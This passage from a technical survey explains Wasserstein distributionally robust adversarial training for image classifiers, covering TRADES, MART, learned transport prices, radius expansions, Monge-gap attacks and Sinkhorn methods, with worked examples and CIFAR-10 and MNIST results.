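With the cost above, this is exactly the worst-case risk at every θ. The second copy of the input is needed only to include the loss on the unaltered input. Without that term, the ordinary data space is enough, by the earlier equality with the ∞-Wasserstein problem.

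TRADES, a method from 2019, trains the network to be accurate on the original image and to give similar predictions nearby. It minimizes the average of

CE(h(x), y) + β max over x′ within ε of KL(h(x′), h(x)).

The two objectives are again identical, but only because the data are duplicated and moving the second copy has infinite transport cost. TRADES is therefore a distributionally robust problem on triples, not a worst-case cross-entropy over a ball around the training data.

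MART gives more weight to the comparison when the network is unsure of the correct label. Its formula in the framework is

BCE(h(x), y) + β(1 − h_y(x)) max over x′ within ε of KL(h(x′), h(x)),

where h_y(x) is the predicted probability of the correct label. BCE is cross-entropy plus a second term, −log(1 − the largest probability of any wrong label). Here the identity holds for an altered method. The original MART searches for the x′ that maximizes cross-entropy, and Bui and colleagues note that their version searches for the largest divergence instead. Because the original attacks one loss and trains on another, it does not minimize the maximum of a single g.

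### Learning the price during training

An infinite cost gives gradient ascent nothing to follow, so the training algorithm uses a cost that is finite everywhere and changes slope at ε:

ĉ(x′, x) = d(x′, x) if d(x′, x) < ε, and ε + (d(x′, x) − ε)/τ otherwise.

A small τ makes the cost rise steeply outside the radius. With τ = 4/255, the value for CIFAR-10, the slope is 1 inside the radius and about 64 outside it. As τ goes to zero, ĉ approaches the cost in the theory, so the standard methods are limiting cases of the methods that use ĉ.

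For each batch of images, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start each attack at a random point within ε of the image.
2. Add or subtract a fixed step η in each pixel, according to the sign of the gradient of g.
3. Move the image back towards the original by ηλ times the gradient of ĉ. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then clip the pixels to their valid range.
4. Replace λ by λ − η_λ(ε − the batch average of ĉ), where η_λ is a learning rate.
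5. Update θ by a gradient step on g at the attacked images.

The pull in step 3 replaces the projection of the image onto the ball of radius ε, and Bui and colleagues call the result a soft ball.

Step 4 is gradient descent on the dual, whose slope in λ is the budget minus the average transport cost of the attacks. For the loss z² with one example at 1, squared cost and a budget of 0.25, the best λ is 3. Suppose training starts at λ = 2 with a learning rate of 1. The attack then has a cost of 1, which is 0.75 over budget, so λ rises to 2.75. The next attack has a cost of about 0.33, so λ rises to about 2.83 and then continues towards 3 in shrinking steps.

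Training can adjust λ to the transport budget at each update while the model's weights also change. Bui and colleagues argue that this passes information between examples. If the attacked examples in a batch stay close to their originals on average, λ falls, which lets every later attack move its example farther.

The attack on images departs from the dual in two ways. First, step 2 uses only the sign of the loss gradient. On MNIST, the gradient of the transport cost was about 600 times larger than that of the loss, so a step combining the two would have pulled the images straight back. But the sign discards the gradient's magnitude, which the exact attack uses. If the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance and the gradient keeps its sign, each pixel settles 1/λ − η from its original value, however steep the loss is. The exact attack on a linear loss moves each pixel by its gradient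 divided by λ, so it moves pixels further where the loss is steeper.

Second, on CIFAR-10 the pull in step 3 uses Euclidean distance, while the update of λ uses the largest change in any pixel. The gradient of the largest change is nonzero for only one pixel, so using it in step 3 would pull back one pixel at a time. But because the two distances differ, the update of λ no longer follows the slope of the function that the attack climbs.

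### The gains reported in 2022

Bui and colleagues compared each standard method with its version in the framework. They trained with radii of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that the networks classified correctly under AutoAttack at the training radius.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, standard | 88.9 | 42.5 | 39.3 |
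| PGD training, learned λ | 90.0 | 44.8 | 41.9 |
| TRADES, standard | 90.9 | 49.1 | 46.7 |
| TRADES, learned λ | 92.2 | 49.9 | 47.8 |
| MART, standard | 90.6 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| MART, learned λ | 92.3 | 49.1 | 48.5 |

The learned version did better in all nine comparisons, though a gain of 0.8 points means only eight more images classified correctly. On the full CIFAR-10 test set with a larger network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.12 to 52.98 per cent for PGD training and from 53.82 to 54.45 per cent for TRADES. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly in both cases.

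The gains were larger for attacks beyond the training radius. Under a PGD attack of radius 0.375 on MNIST, accuracy was 6.8 per cent with standard PGD training and 79.2 per cent with the learned version. On CIFAR-10, at radius 20/255, accuracy was 3.6 per cent with standard PGD training and 7.1 per cent with the learned version.

A larger radius alone does not account for the gain from the soft ball, although the soft ball does let training attacks go farther. On CIFAR-10, where ε is about 0.031, the largest pixel change averaged 0.034 by the end of training. To test the effect of radius, Bui and colleagues ran standard PGD training with larger radii. Accuracy under the usual PGD attack rose only from 46.0 to 46.7 per cent at ε = 0.034 and fell to 44.9 at 0.037, while the learned version reached 48.9.

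The Wasserstein budget doesn't seem to account for it either. If the average of ĉ is at most ε, then images move beyond the radius by at most τε on average. For CIFAR-10 that is about 0.0005, or an eighth of one step on the 255-step brightness scale, so the exact problem is almost the same as fixed-radius training. The measured excess was more than 0.002, so by this calculation the attacks lay outside the ambiguity set, and step 4 should have raised λ. Yet Bui and colleagues report that λ tends to fall to zero and stay there. That is hard to reconcile with the measured distances, because at λ = 0 there is no penalty for leaving the radius, and ten steps of 2/255 could take a pixel far past it.

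The experiments are good evidence that this way of searching for attacks improves training on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence for the distributional theory behind it. They do not measure robustness to an adversary with a budget shared across images, because every test attack limited the change to each image separately.

### Removing the price by expanding in the radius

The second approach solves the dual approximately for a small Wasserstein radius δ. Suppose the labels stay fixed and the transport cost is the p-th power of the distance, with 1 < p < ∞, and define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Let gᵢ be the dual norm of the input gradient of the loss f at example i, which is the fastest rate at which moving the example can raise its loss.

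For a short move of length t in the steepest direction, the loss rises by about gᵢt. The attack on example i therefore maximizes gᵢt − λt^p. Setting the derivative to zero gives

tᵢ = (gᵢ/(λp))^(q−1),

because 1/(p − 1) equals q − 1. The gain after the penalty is gᵢtᵢ/q. Now define

Υ = ( (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ^q )^(1/q),

which is the L^q norm of the gradient lengths over the examples. Substituting the gains into the dual gives

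minimize over λ: λδ^p + (1/n) Σᵢ f(zᵢ) + Υ^q (λp)^(1−q)/q.

The derivative in λ vanishes when λp = Υ/δ^(p−1). At that price the first term is δΥ/p and the last is δΥ/q. These add up to δΥ, so

R_p(δ) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(zᵢ) + δΥ.

The multiplier λ no longer appears. Its optimal value grows without bound as the radius δ shrinks, which is one reason a fixed λ is hard to choose when δ is small.

If the gradient of the loss is L-Lipschitz, a move of length t changes the loss by gᵢt, with an error of at most Lt²/2. For p ≥ 2, the budget also limits the average of t² to at most δ². If inputs can move freely, the approximation to the worst-case risk is therefore off by at most Lδ²/2 in either direction. In linear regression with squared loss, the gradient penalty omits a term of exactly this size.

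In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), Bai, Jiang and colleagues base their method on this expansion. They take the expansion from a 2021 theorem by Bartl and colleagues and assume a Lipschitz loss instead of a Lipschitz gradient. The error is then smaller than any fixed multiple of δ once δ is small enough, but the theorem does not bound the error at any particular δ. They think the expansion suits gradient-based training better than duality does.

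### An attack with a different step for each example

Substituting the best λ into the formula for tᵢ gives the length of each move:

tᵢ = δ (gᵢ/Υ)^(q−1).

The average of tᵢ^p equals δ^p, so the moves use the whole budget. For two examples with gradient lengths 1 and 7, the steps are as follows.

| p | Υ | Step where the gradient is 1 | Step where the gradient is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.2δ | 1.4δ |
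| 4 | 4.39 | 0.61δ | 1.17δ |
| ∞ | 4 | δ | δ |

For p = 2, the step is proportional to the gradient, just as the exact radii in linear regression were proportional to the residuals. For p = ∞, q is 1 and every step has length δ.

The norm determines the direction in which the attack moves each image. If distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the steepest direction changes every coordinate by the same amount, with the sign of that coordinate's gradient. At p = ∞, the attack adds δ times the sign of the gradient, which is the fast gradient sign method. Bai and colleagues also take many small steps and recompute the gradients each time, which at p = ∞ is projected gradient descent (PGD). For finite p, the projection after each step must bring the whole set of attacked images back into the Wasserstein ball, because the images share one budget.

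With cross-entropy, this attack would again spend much of the budget on images that are already misclassified. Bai and colleagues propose a replacement they call the rectified difference of logits ratio, or ReDLR. For a correctly classified image, it is

−(highest score − second-highest score)/(highest score − third-highest score),

and for a misclassified image it is zero. Misclassified images then have no gradient and stay where they are. In tests on CIFAR-10, ReDLR gave stronger distributional attacks than either cross-entropy or the unrectified ratio.

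The step still depends on an image's gradient, not on its distance from the decision boundary, which the two-stage attack of Le and colleagues searches for.

### Where the expansion stops being reliable

The error bound Lδ²/2 is small compared with the penalty δΥ only if δ is well below 2Υ/L. For well-trained classifiers, this condition can fail even at very small radii, because cross-entropy is almost flat at confidently classified examples and steep near the decision boundary.

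In an example with two labels and a logistic loss, the score difference is 8 and falls by 10 per unit of distance. The loss is 0.0003 and its gradient is 0.0034. For p = ∞ and δ = 1, the expansion gives a worst-case loss of 0.0037, but the attack lowers the score difference to −2, where the loss is 2.13. Since 2Υ/L is about 0.0003, the expansion is reliable only at radii far smaller than the distance of 0.8 to the boundary.

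Kinks cause a similar error. Just below the kink of max(0, z), the gradient is zero, so the expansion predicts no increase at any radius. Classification error is the extreme case, since its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary.

The formula also fails at p = 1, where worst-case risk can depend on the slope of the loss far from the data, as it did for the logistic loss. Finally, it assumes that an input can move in either direction, but a black pixel can only become brighter.

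Recomputing the gradient after each small step, as the iterated attack does, avoids some of these errors. In the logistic example, it would account for the gradient growing as the steps approach the boundary. But the attack can still stop at a local maximum, and the first gradients still influence how it divides the budget among images.

Bai and colleagues also use the expansion to estimate a network's accuracy under distributional attack, which is much faster than running AutoAttack. The estimate becomes accurate as δ goes to zero, but it would need a bound on the remainder to serve as a guarantee at a fixed radius such as 8/255.

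### Fine-tuning networks against a W₂ adversary

The 2023 paper suggested two training methods without testing them. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) turned the attack into a training method that extends TRADES. Training minimizes the network's cross-entropy on the original images plus six times the cross-entropy between its predictions on the original and attacked images. The attacked images share a W₂ budget, with distance measured by the largest change in any pixel.

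The attack maximizes ReDLR, but the weight updates use cross-entropy because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images, so the network could not learn from them. Like the original MART, the method therefore maximizes one loss in the attack and minimizes another in training, so even with perfect attacks it would not minimize the worst-case risk of either loss.

A shared budget is awkward for training in batches, since Υ depends on the whole training set and changes with every update. Bai and colleagues estimate Υ from a random tenth of the training images before each batch, then give the batch a radius of δΥ_B/Υ, where Υ_B is Υ computed on the batch alone. If two batches of equal size have Υ_B of 1 and 7, Υ is 5 and the batches get radii of 0.2δ and 1.4δ. The squares of these radii average δ², so the attacks on all batches together would respect the budget if the weights stayed fixed. On five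 networks, accuracy under this batch attack was up to about 7 points higher than under the attack on the full set.

They used the method to fine-tune five networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist fixed-radius attacks. The original TRADES network and one by Chen and Lee had been trained only on CIFAR-10 images. The network by Gowal and colleagues had been trained with extra real images, and those by Cui and colleagues and Wang and colleagues with 20 million synthetic images each. Before fine-tuning, the researchers either reset the last layer or added a little noise to all the weights. They then trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for at most 20 epochs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning, with a radius of 8/255 for both attacks.

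| Network | Unaltered images | Fixed-radius attack | W₂ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen and Lee | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui and colleagues | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| Wang and colleagues | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

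Accuracy under the W₂ attack rose for all five networks. Accuracy under the fixed-radius attack rose only for the two networks trained without extra data, and all five lost some accuracy on unaltered images. Bai and colleagues attribute the other three networks' losses under the fixed-radius attack to fine-tuning on far fewer images than their original training used. They do not expect the method to improve every pretrained network, and sampling a tenth of the data for each batch would not be feasible with 20 million images. They suggest training from scratch on an objective that includes both adversaries, but left this for future work because of the computation it needs.

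The results also depend on the settings. The table shows the best configuration for each network, chosen from eight where full results are available. For the network by Gowal and colleagues, the other seven configurations all lowered accuracy under the W₂ attack. For the original TRADES network, retraining only the last layer reduced both kinds of robustness, while training all the layers improved both.

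The W₂ accuracies were measured with the same kind of gradient attack used in training, and this attack overstates robustness. Le and colleagues tested the networks of Cui and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues before fine-tuning, at the same radius. Their accuracies were 50.96 and 52.34 per cent under the gradient attack, but 35.17 and 34.73 per cent under the two-stage attack. That drop of 16 to 18 points is larger than any gain in the table. Le and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned versions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would hold against the two-stage attack.

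## Neural networks whose worst perturbations cannot be found exactly

Strong duality holds whatever the shape of the loss, but when the penalized loss is not concave, gradient ascent may return a value far below φ_λ.

### Which quantities bound which

For a fixed model and multiplier λ, let T(zᵢ) be the point that an attack returns for example i. Let ℓ_T be the average loss at these points and ρ_T their average transport cost. The training program then computes V_T = ℓ_T − λρ_T, while the dual uses F, the average of φ_λ over the examples. The attack's error, e(T) = F − V_T, is never negative.

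As in the earlier bound for WRM, weak duality and the fact that the attack stays within the budget ρ_T give

ℓ_T ≤ R(ρ_T) ≤ λρ_T + F = ℓ_T + e(T).

The loss under attack is therefore a lower bound on worst-case risk, and it falls short by at most the attack's error. Replacing F with V_T in the upper bound λρ + F gives ℓ_T at ρ_T, which is the same lower bound. At other budgets, the result can be above or below the worst-case risk. If the trainer also minimizes over λ, the result does not exceed the worst-case risk at any budget, because V_T is at most F for every λ.

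Gradient ascent on the penalized loss can miss the maximum, just as PGD did at a fixed radius with the loss 1 + 0.3z − z³. Take the same loss and suppose there is one example at 0, data points must lie between −1 and 1, the cost is squared distance, and λ = 0.2. Gradient ascent stops near z = 0.26, where the penalized loss is 1.05, but the penalized loss is 1.5 at z = −1.

| Budget ρ | Computed bound, λρ + V_T | Valid bound, λρ + F | Exact worst-case risk |
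|---|---|---|---|
| 0.066 | 1.060 | 1.513 | 1.071 |
| 0.5 | 1.147 | 1.6 | 1.363 |
| 1 | 1.247 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The computed bound is only slightly too low at the attack's budget of 0.066, but at larger budgets it leaves out most of the damage an adversary could do.

A valid upper bound needs information that gradient ascent doesn't supply, such as a limit G on how much the loss changes per unit of distance. With that limit, φ_λ exceeds the ordinary loss by at most G²/(4λ), and minimizing over λ bounds the worst-case risk by the average loss plus G√ρ. But finding the smallest such G for a neural network is NP-hard. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* cites upper bounds on G of around a million, which are too large to give a useful guarantee.

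Statistical guarantees for the exact worst-case risk don't carry over to the computed one either. Le and Malick prove that, with high probability, the worst-case risk around the sample is at least the true risk for every model in a family at once. When the sample size n is large enough, the budget only needs to exceed a constant divided by √n. Their theorem covers bounded data and continuous losses, including those of networks with ReLU activations or max-pooling, although the constant grows with the number of parameters. An approximate attack gives a value below the worst-case risk, so that value may also be below the true risk.

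The attack's error also affects the trained model. Suppose that the loss is convex in θ, and let g be its average gradient in θ at the attacked points, computed at the current parameters θₜ. For any other θ, the same attacked points give a lower bound on F(θ), and convexity then gives

F(θ) ≥ F(θₜ) − e(T) + gᵀ(θ − θₜ).

Each training step thus follows an approximate subgradient of F. For convex losses, *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* bounds the excess risk of the average parameters after N steps of suitable size. If no gradient is longer than G_θ and training starts at distance D from the best parameters, this excess risk is at most G_θD/√N plus the average attack error. Longer training shrinks only the first term. The paper predicts similar behaviour near local minima of nonconvex losses but does not prove it.

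### All the attacks as one transport map

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, a preprint, starts by writing the n separate attacks as one problem:

F = max over maps T of (1/n) Σᵢ [ f(T(zᵢ)) − λ‖T(zᵢ) − zᵢ‖² ].

This doesn't make the problem any easier, but it shows that the best attacks on different examples constrain one another. The n objectives differ only in the point zᵢ from which they measure distance. Suppose that T* is an optimal map, and take any k examples and any permutation σ of them. Since T*(zᵢ) is the best destination for zᵢ, it is at least as good as the best destination of example σ(i):

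f(T*(zᵢ)) − λ‖T*(zᵢ) − zᵢ‖² ≥ f(T*(z_σ(i))) − λ‖T*(z_σ(i)) − zᵢ‖².

Now add these inequalities over the k examples. The same k losses appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

Σᵢ ‖T*(zᵢ) − zᵢ‖² ≤ Σᵢ ‖T*(z_σ(i)) − zᵢ‖².

Exchanging destinations therefore cannot reduce the total squared distance, a property called cyclical monotonicity. The proof does not assume concavity or a continuous data distribution.

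An attack without this property wastes part of its transport. The Monge gap M(T) measures the waste. It is the average squared distance that T moves the examples, minus the squared W₂ distance between the original and the attacked distributions. If we keep the attacked points but pair them with the examples in the cheapest way, the expected loss stays the same and the average squared distance falls by M(T). The penalized objective then rises by λM(T), and it still can't exceed F. Hence

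e(T) ≥ λM(T).

The converse is false, because an attack can have a Monge gap of zero and a large error. For instance, leaving every example in place gives a Monge gap of zero but usually falls well short of the maximum.

Fixed labels also restrict the theorem to examples with the same label, because the losses cancel only if the loss at a destination doesn't depend on which example moves there. Suppose class A has an example at −0.1, class B has one at 0.1, and the classifier uses the logistic loss with score x in favour of B. At λ = ½, the penalized losses are strongly concave, and the exact attack moves the A example to about 0.53 and the B example to about −0.53, so they cross. If we ignored the labels, we would compute a Monge gap of 0.21, even though the attack's error is zero. For classification, the gap bounds the error only if the transport plans used to compute it keep the labels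 fixed.

### Two particles and two peaks

In one dimension, gradient ascent with small enough steps never wastes transport, because the moving points cannot cross. If two points met, the loss gradient would be the same for both, but the penalty would pull each back towards its own starting point. Gradient ascent can still miss the global maximum, as in the cubic example.

In two dimensions, gradient ascent can move particles farther in total than is needed to reach the same final positions. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* gives an example where the loss has two peaks, one of height 200 at (6, 2) and one of height 500 at (−6, −2). Both are narrow ridges, eight times as wide horizontally as vertically. With λ = 3, gradient ascent moves one particle from (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98), near the lower peak, and another from (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), near the higher one, so they pass each other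 horizontally.

We can work out the cost of this from the coordinates.

| Destinations | Average squared distance | Average penalized loss |
|---|---|---|
| As gradient ascent leaves them | 18.3 | 258.8 |
| Exchanged | 14.0 | 271.7 |
| Both particles near the higher peak | 21.7 | 403.5 |
| Exact maximum for each particle | 23.6 | 405.5 |

The Monge gap is 4.3, and multiplying it by λ gives the 12.9 that the exchange gains. The attack's error is about 147, so wasted transport accounts for less than a tenth of it. Most of the error comes from the first particle stopping near the lower peak. The Monge gap therefore shows that there is an error but greatly understates its size.

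### Sharing destinations across a batch

The table suggests a stronger repair than exchanging destinations, which is to let several examples choose the same one. This is how Multi-start Particle Ascent (MPA), the first of the preprint's two methods, works. For each batch of B examples, it proceeds as follows:

1. Put the current positions of all B attacked points into a pool. At the start, these are the examples themselves.
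2. Move each example's attacked point to the position in the pool where that example's own penalized loss is highest.
3. From there, take a number of gradient ascent steps on that example's penalized loss.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for a set number of rounds, then reassign once more.
5. Update θ by a gradient step on the loss at the final points.

In the two-peak example, the first particle's penalized loss is 34.3 where it starts and 61.6 at the second particle's starting point. MPA therefore moves the first particle there before any ascent, and the particle then climbs the higher peak.

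After the final reassignment, no example would do better at another example's destination. By the same cancellation argument, this implies cyclical monotonicity within the batch. The condition is stronger than cyclical monotonicity because it depends on the loss at each destination as well as the distances. Reassignment requires B² comparisons per round, and the attacks it produces apply only to the current batch.

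The preprint proves that, with a large enough batch, MPA comes within any chosen tolerance of the global maximum with high probability. The theorem holds at every positive λ, whereas ordinary ascent needs λ to be large enough for strong concavity. It assumes a loss with Lipschitz gradients and a data distribution with positive density everywhere. The proof relies more on the pool than on the ascent, because in a very large batch some training example already lies close to almost every best destination.

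In high dimensions, such a batch is impossibly large. Even for normally distributed data, its size grows at least like the tolerance to the power −m/2, where m is the dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so halving the tolerance would multiply the required batch size by about 2 to the power 1,536. MPA may still be a good heuristic for images, but the theorem does not explain why it would be.

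### A map built from a convex network

The second method trains a neural network to produce the attacks. We can see why a convex function is involved by expanding the square in the penalized loss:

φ_λ(ẑ) + λ‖ẑ‖² = sup over z of [ f(z) − λ‖z‖² + 2λ zᵀẑ ].

For each z, the bracket is linear in ẑ, so the right side is a convex function of ẑ even if f is not concave. Where it is differentiable, its gradient is 2λ times the best destination, so the optimal attack is the gradient of the convex function ψ obtained by dividing the right side by 2λ. By a theorem of Rockafellar, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it selects gradients (or subgradients, at kinks) of some convex function.

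*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* models ψ with an input-convex neural network. The weights between hidden layers are positive, the activation function is convex and nondecreasing, and direct connections from the input can have weights of either sign. Each of these operations preserves convexity. The last layer adds a convex quadratic term. Since the gradient of ½‖ẑ‖² is ẑ, this term lets training start from a map that barely moves the examples.

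Training alternates between a few ascent steps on the parameters of ψ, which raise the average penalized loss of the batch, and one descent step on θ, which lowers the loss at the attacked points. Unlike MPA, the method learns a map that also applies to new examples.

The construction guarantees a zero Monge gap in exact arithmetic, but it does not guarantee a strong attack. Even the initial map has zero gap, though it barely moves the examples. The objective is still nonconcave, so the ascent can stop at a poor map.

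### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them with Euclidean perturbations of radius 0.5. The table gives accuracy in per cent and training time in seconds.

| Method | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack | Monge gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 | none | not given |
| Penalized ascent | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 | 0.00080 | 1,320 |
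| Fixed radius | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 | 0.00081 | 659 |
| Unconstrained network map | 89.46 | 50.34 | 44.27 | 0.00325 | 11,051 |
| MPA | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 | 0.00047 | 3,612 |
| Convex-network map | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 | 0.0000001 | 4,037 |

"Penalized ascent" is the method of Sinha and colleagues with λ too small for strong concavity. Compared with penalized ascent, reassignment raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.6 points, and the convex-network map raised it by 8.9. Both new methods were also more accurate on unaltered images than penalized ascent or fixed-radius training. According to the text of the preprint, the convex-network method is faster than every other distributionally robust baseline, but in the preprint's table penalized ascent took about a third as long.

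The convex-network classifier's accuracy is only 0.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while that of the classifier trained with penalized ascent is 3.55 points lower. A large gap can be a sign that training has made the network's gradients less useful to PGD without making the network robust. The small gap is reassuring, but the preprint's claim that it certifies real robustness is too strong, because AutoAttack is also approximate and gives only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation.

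The results are weaker evidence for the role of the Monge gap. The two most robust classifiers have the smallest gaps, but the gap for penalized ascent is only about 0.3 per cent of the squared test radius, so wasted transport alone probably doesn't explain a difference of several points. Pooled starting points and a learned map also change which local maxima the attack reaches, and in the two-peak example this mattered much more than the wasted transport. The table has no standard errors across training runs.

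On images with artificial noise, blur and weather effects, averaged over five levels of severity, MPA classified 83.23 per cent correctly, compared with 82.77 for the convex-network method and 81.92 for ordinary training. The advantage over ordinary training came from the more severe corruptions, and ordinary training did best at the two mildest levels. Ordinary training also did best on two newly collected sets of natural test images, including CIFAR-10.1, where it classified 87.12 per cent correctly, compared with 82.56 for the convex-network method.

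In a control task, policies had to balance a pole of uncertain mass and length on a cart. The policy trained with the convex-network map kept the pole up longest in every test environment, including some outside the training range, and MPA came second.

The preprint does not aim for the highest possible accuracy. It leaves out the extra regularization that leading training pipelines use and presents both methods as additions to such pipelines. The comparison therefore ranks the attacks within one set-up but does not show whether the gains persist in stronger pipelines.

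### Replacing the maximum with an average of exponentials

The methods so far search for one worst point per example. García Trillos and García Trillos instead spread each example's probability over many copies, giving more weight to those with high penalized loss. If the model and the copies' positions stay fixed, each copy's weight after time t is proportional to its starting weight times exp(κt × penalized loss), where κ is the rate at which weights change.

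Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, obtain similar weights by changing the ambiguity set. The trainer chooses a reference measure ν on the data space, such as ordinary volume or a Gaussian distribution. Let Qᵢ describe where the adversary sends the probability of example i, and let qᵢ be its density relative to ν. The adversary must satisfy

(1/n) Σᵢ E_{Qᵢ}[ c(Z, zᵢ) + τ log qᵢ(Z) ] ≤ ρ.

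The Sinkhorn distance from P̂ to P is the smallest value of the left side over all plans that turn P̂ into P. The logarithmic term, weighted by τ, penalizes concentrated distributions. If ν is continuous, sending an example's whole probability to one point would make this term infinite.

To derive the dual, attach a multiplier λ to the constraint. For each example, the adversary then maximizes

E_{Qᵢ}[ f(Z) − λc(Z, zᵢ) − λτ log qᵢ(Z) ].

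Let Aᵢ be the integral of exp((f(z) − λc(z, zᵢ))/(λτ)) with respect to ν, and let Qᵢ* have this exponential, divided by Aᵢ, as its density. Substituting the logarithm of that density for the loss and the transport cost turns the expression above into

λτ log Aᵢ − λτ KL(Qᵢ, Qᵢ*).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero when Qᵢ = Qᵢ*, so the maximum is λτ log Aᵢ. The dual is therefore

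minimize over λ ≥ 0: λρ + (λτ/n) Σᵢ log ∫ exp( (f(z) − λc(z, zᵢ))/(λτ) ) dν(z).

Each example now contributes the logarithm of an integral instead of φ_λ. The slope of this objective in λ is ρ minus the left side of the constraint at the Qᵢ*. If the minimum is at a positive λ, the slope there is zero, so the Qᵢ* satisfy the constraint with equality. Their expected loss then equals the dual value, which proves strong duality in this case. Wang and colleagues prove strong duality under weak conditions for any measurable loss and any reference distribution.

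As τ goes to zero, the dual objective approaches the Wasserstein one, provided ν covers the whole data space. Suppose ν gives probability ½ to each of two points, whose penalized losses are 1 and 0. The maximum is 1, and the soft version is 0.62 at λτ = 1, 0.93 at λτ = 0.1 and 0.99 at λτ = 0.01.

For positive τ, the Sinkhorn problem does not in general give an upper bound on Wasserstein risk. If ν is a probability distribution, the average of the logarithmic term can't be negative. The Sinkhorn ball then lies inside the Wasserstein ball with the same budget, so the worst-case risk over it is no higher.

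### Noisy copies and their weights

The integral has a simpler interpretation when ν is volume and the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance. Replace each example with a Gaussian cloud of noisy copies, with variance τ in every coordinate, and call it Kᵢ. The dual objective becomes

λρ̄ + (λτ/n) Σᵢ log E_{Kᵢ}[ exp(f(Z)/(λτ)) ],

where ρ̄ is the budget that remains after adding the noise. The adversary reweights the copies within each cloud, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clouds can be at most ρ̄/τ. If ρ̄ = 0, the method is ordinary training on noisy data.

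The budgets ρ in the Sinkhorn and Wasserstein problems are therefore not comparable. For d coordinates, ρ̄ = ρ + (τd/2) log(2πτ). With 3,072 pixel values and τ = 0.01, the Sinkhorn ball is empty unless ρ is at least 42.5.

For a linear loss with slope vector a, the worst-case risk is the average loss plus √(2ρ̄) times the length of a. This is the Wasserstein formula with ρ̄ in place of ρ. In linear regression with fixed labels, the dual has an extra term, −(λτ/2) log(1 − 2b²/λ), where b is the Euclidean length of the coefficients. This term penalizes large coefficients even if the model fits every example exactly, because noise in the inputs still causes errors.

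The worst-case distribution has a density over the whole space, rather than concentrating on at most n + 1 points. Wang and colleagues consider the smooth version more plausible when the population is continuous. That is a good argument for uncertain demand or investment returns, but it is less persuasive for adversarial examples, since an attacker can choose a single worst input.

### The bias and cost of sampling

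Training can estimate each expectation from m random copies, so it no longer needs to find a maximum. But the logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of a sample mean is on average below the logarithm of the true mean. Sampling therefore tends to make the objective too low, as an approximate attack does. In the two-point example at λτ = 0.1, the exact value is 0.93, while the average estimate is 0.5 from one copy, 0.72 from two and 0.87 from four.

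The gradient is biased too. Wang and colleagues consider losses that are convex in θ, bounded and Lipschitz. At a fixed λ, a straightforward method that uses many copies for each gradient needs on the order of δ^(−3) samples to come within δ of the optimum. They reduce this to δ^(−2), up to logarithmic factors, with a multilevel estimator:

1. Pick a level j between 0 and L at random, with each level half as likely as the one below it.
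2. Draw 2^j noisy copies of a training example.
3. Compute the gradient from all the copies, and subtract the average of the gradients from the two halves. At level 0, keep the gradient from the single copy.
4. Divide the result by the probability of having picked level j.

On average, the differences add up to the gradient that 2^L copies would give. For L = 10, this takes an average of about 5.5 copies instead of 1,024. A separate search then finds λ, because gradient estimates for λ become unstable when λ is small. The trainer can instead fix λ and tune it, as in WRM.

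The work grows in proportion to δ^(−2) as the required accuracy increases, and the constant of proportionality can be very large. Suppose a classifier fails in a region containing one millionth of a cloud's probability, with a loss of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. At λτ = 0.01, that region raises the exact soft maximum to 0.86. But a thousand random copies have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including a point from it, and without such a point the estimate is zero. Gradient ascent might find the region quickly if the loss slopes up towards it. A larger λτ makes the estimate more reliable but gives rare failures less weight in the objective.

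Wang and colleagues report that, on inventory, portfolio and adversarial classification problems, the method consistently had better out-of-sample performance and shorter computing times than Wasserstein, Kullback–Leibler and ordinary training. The advantage was much smaller in the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*. Sinkhorn training reached 49.61 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack in 6,241 seconds, compared with 48.86 per cent for penalized ascent and 50.26 per cent for fixed-radius training. Another method, which samples from the same kind of worst-case distribution by moving weighted particles, reached 50.37 per cent in 6,396 seconds.
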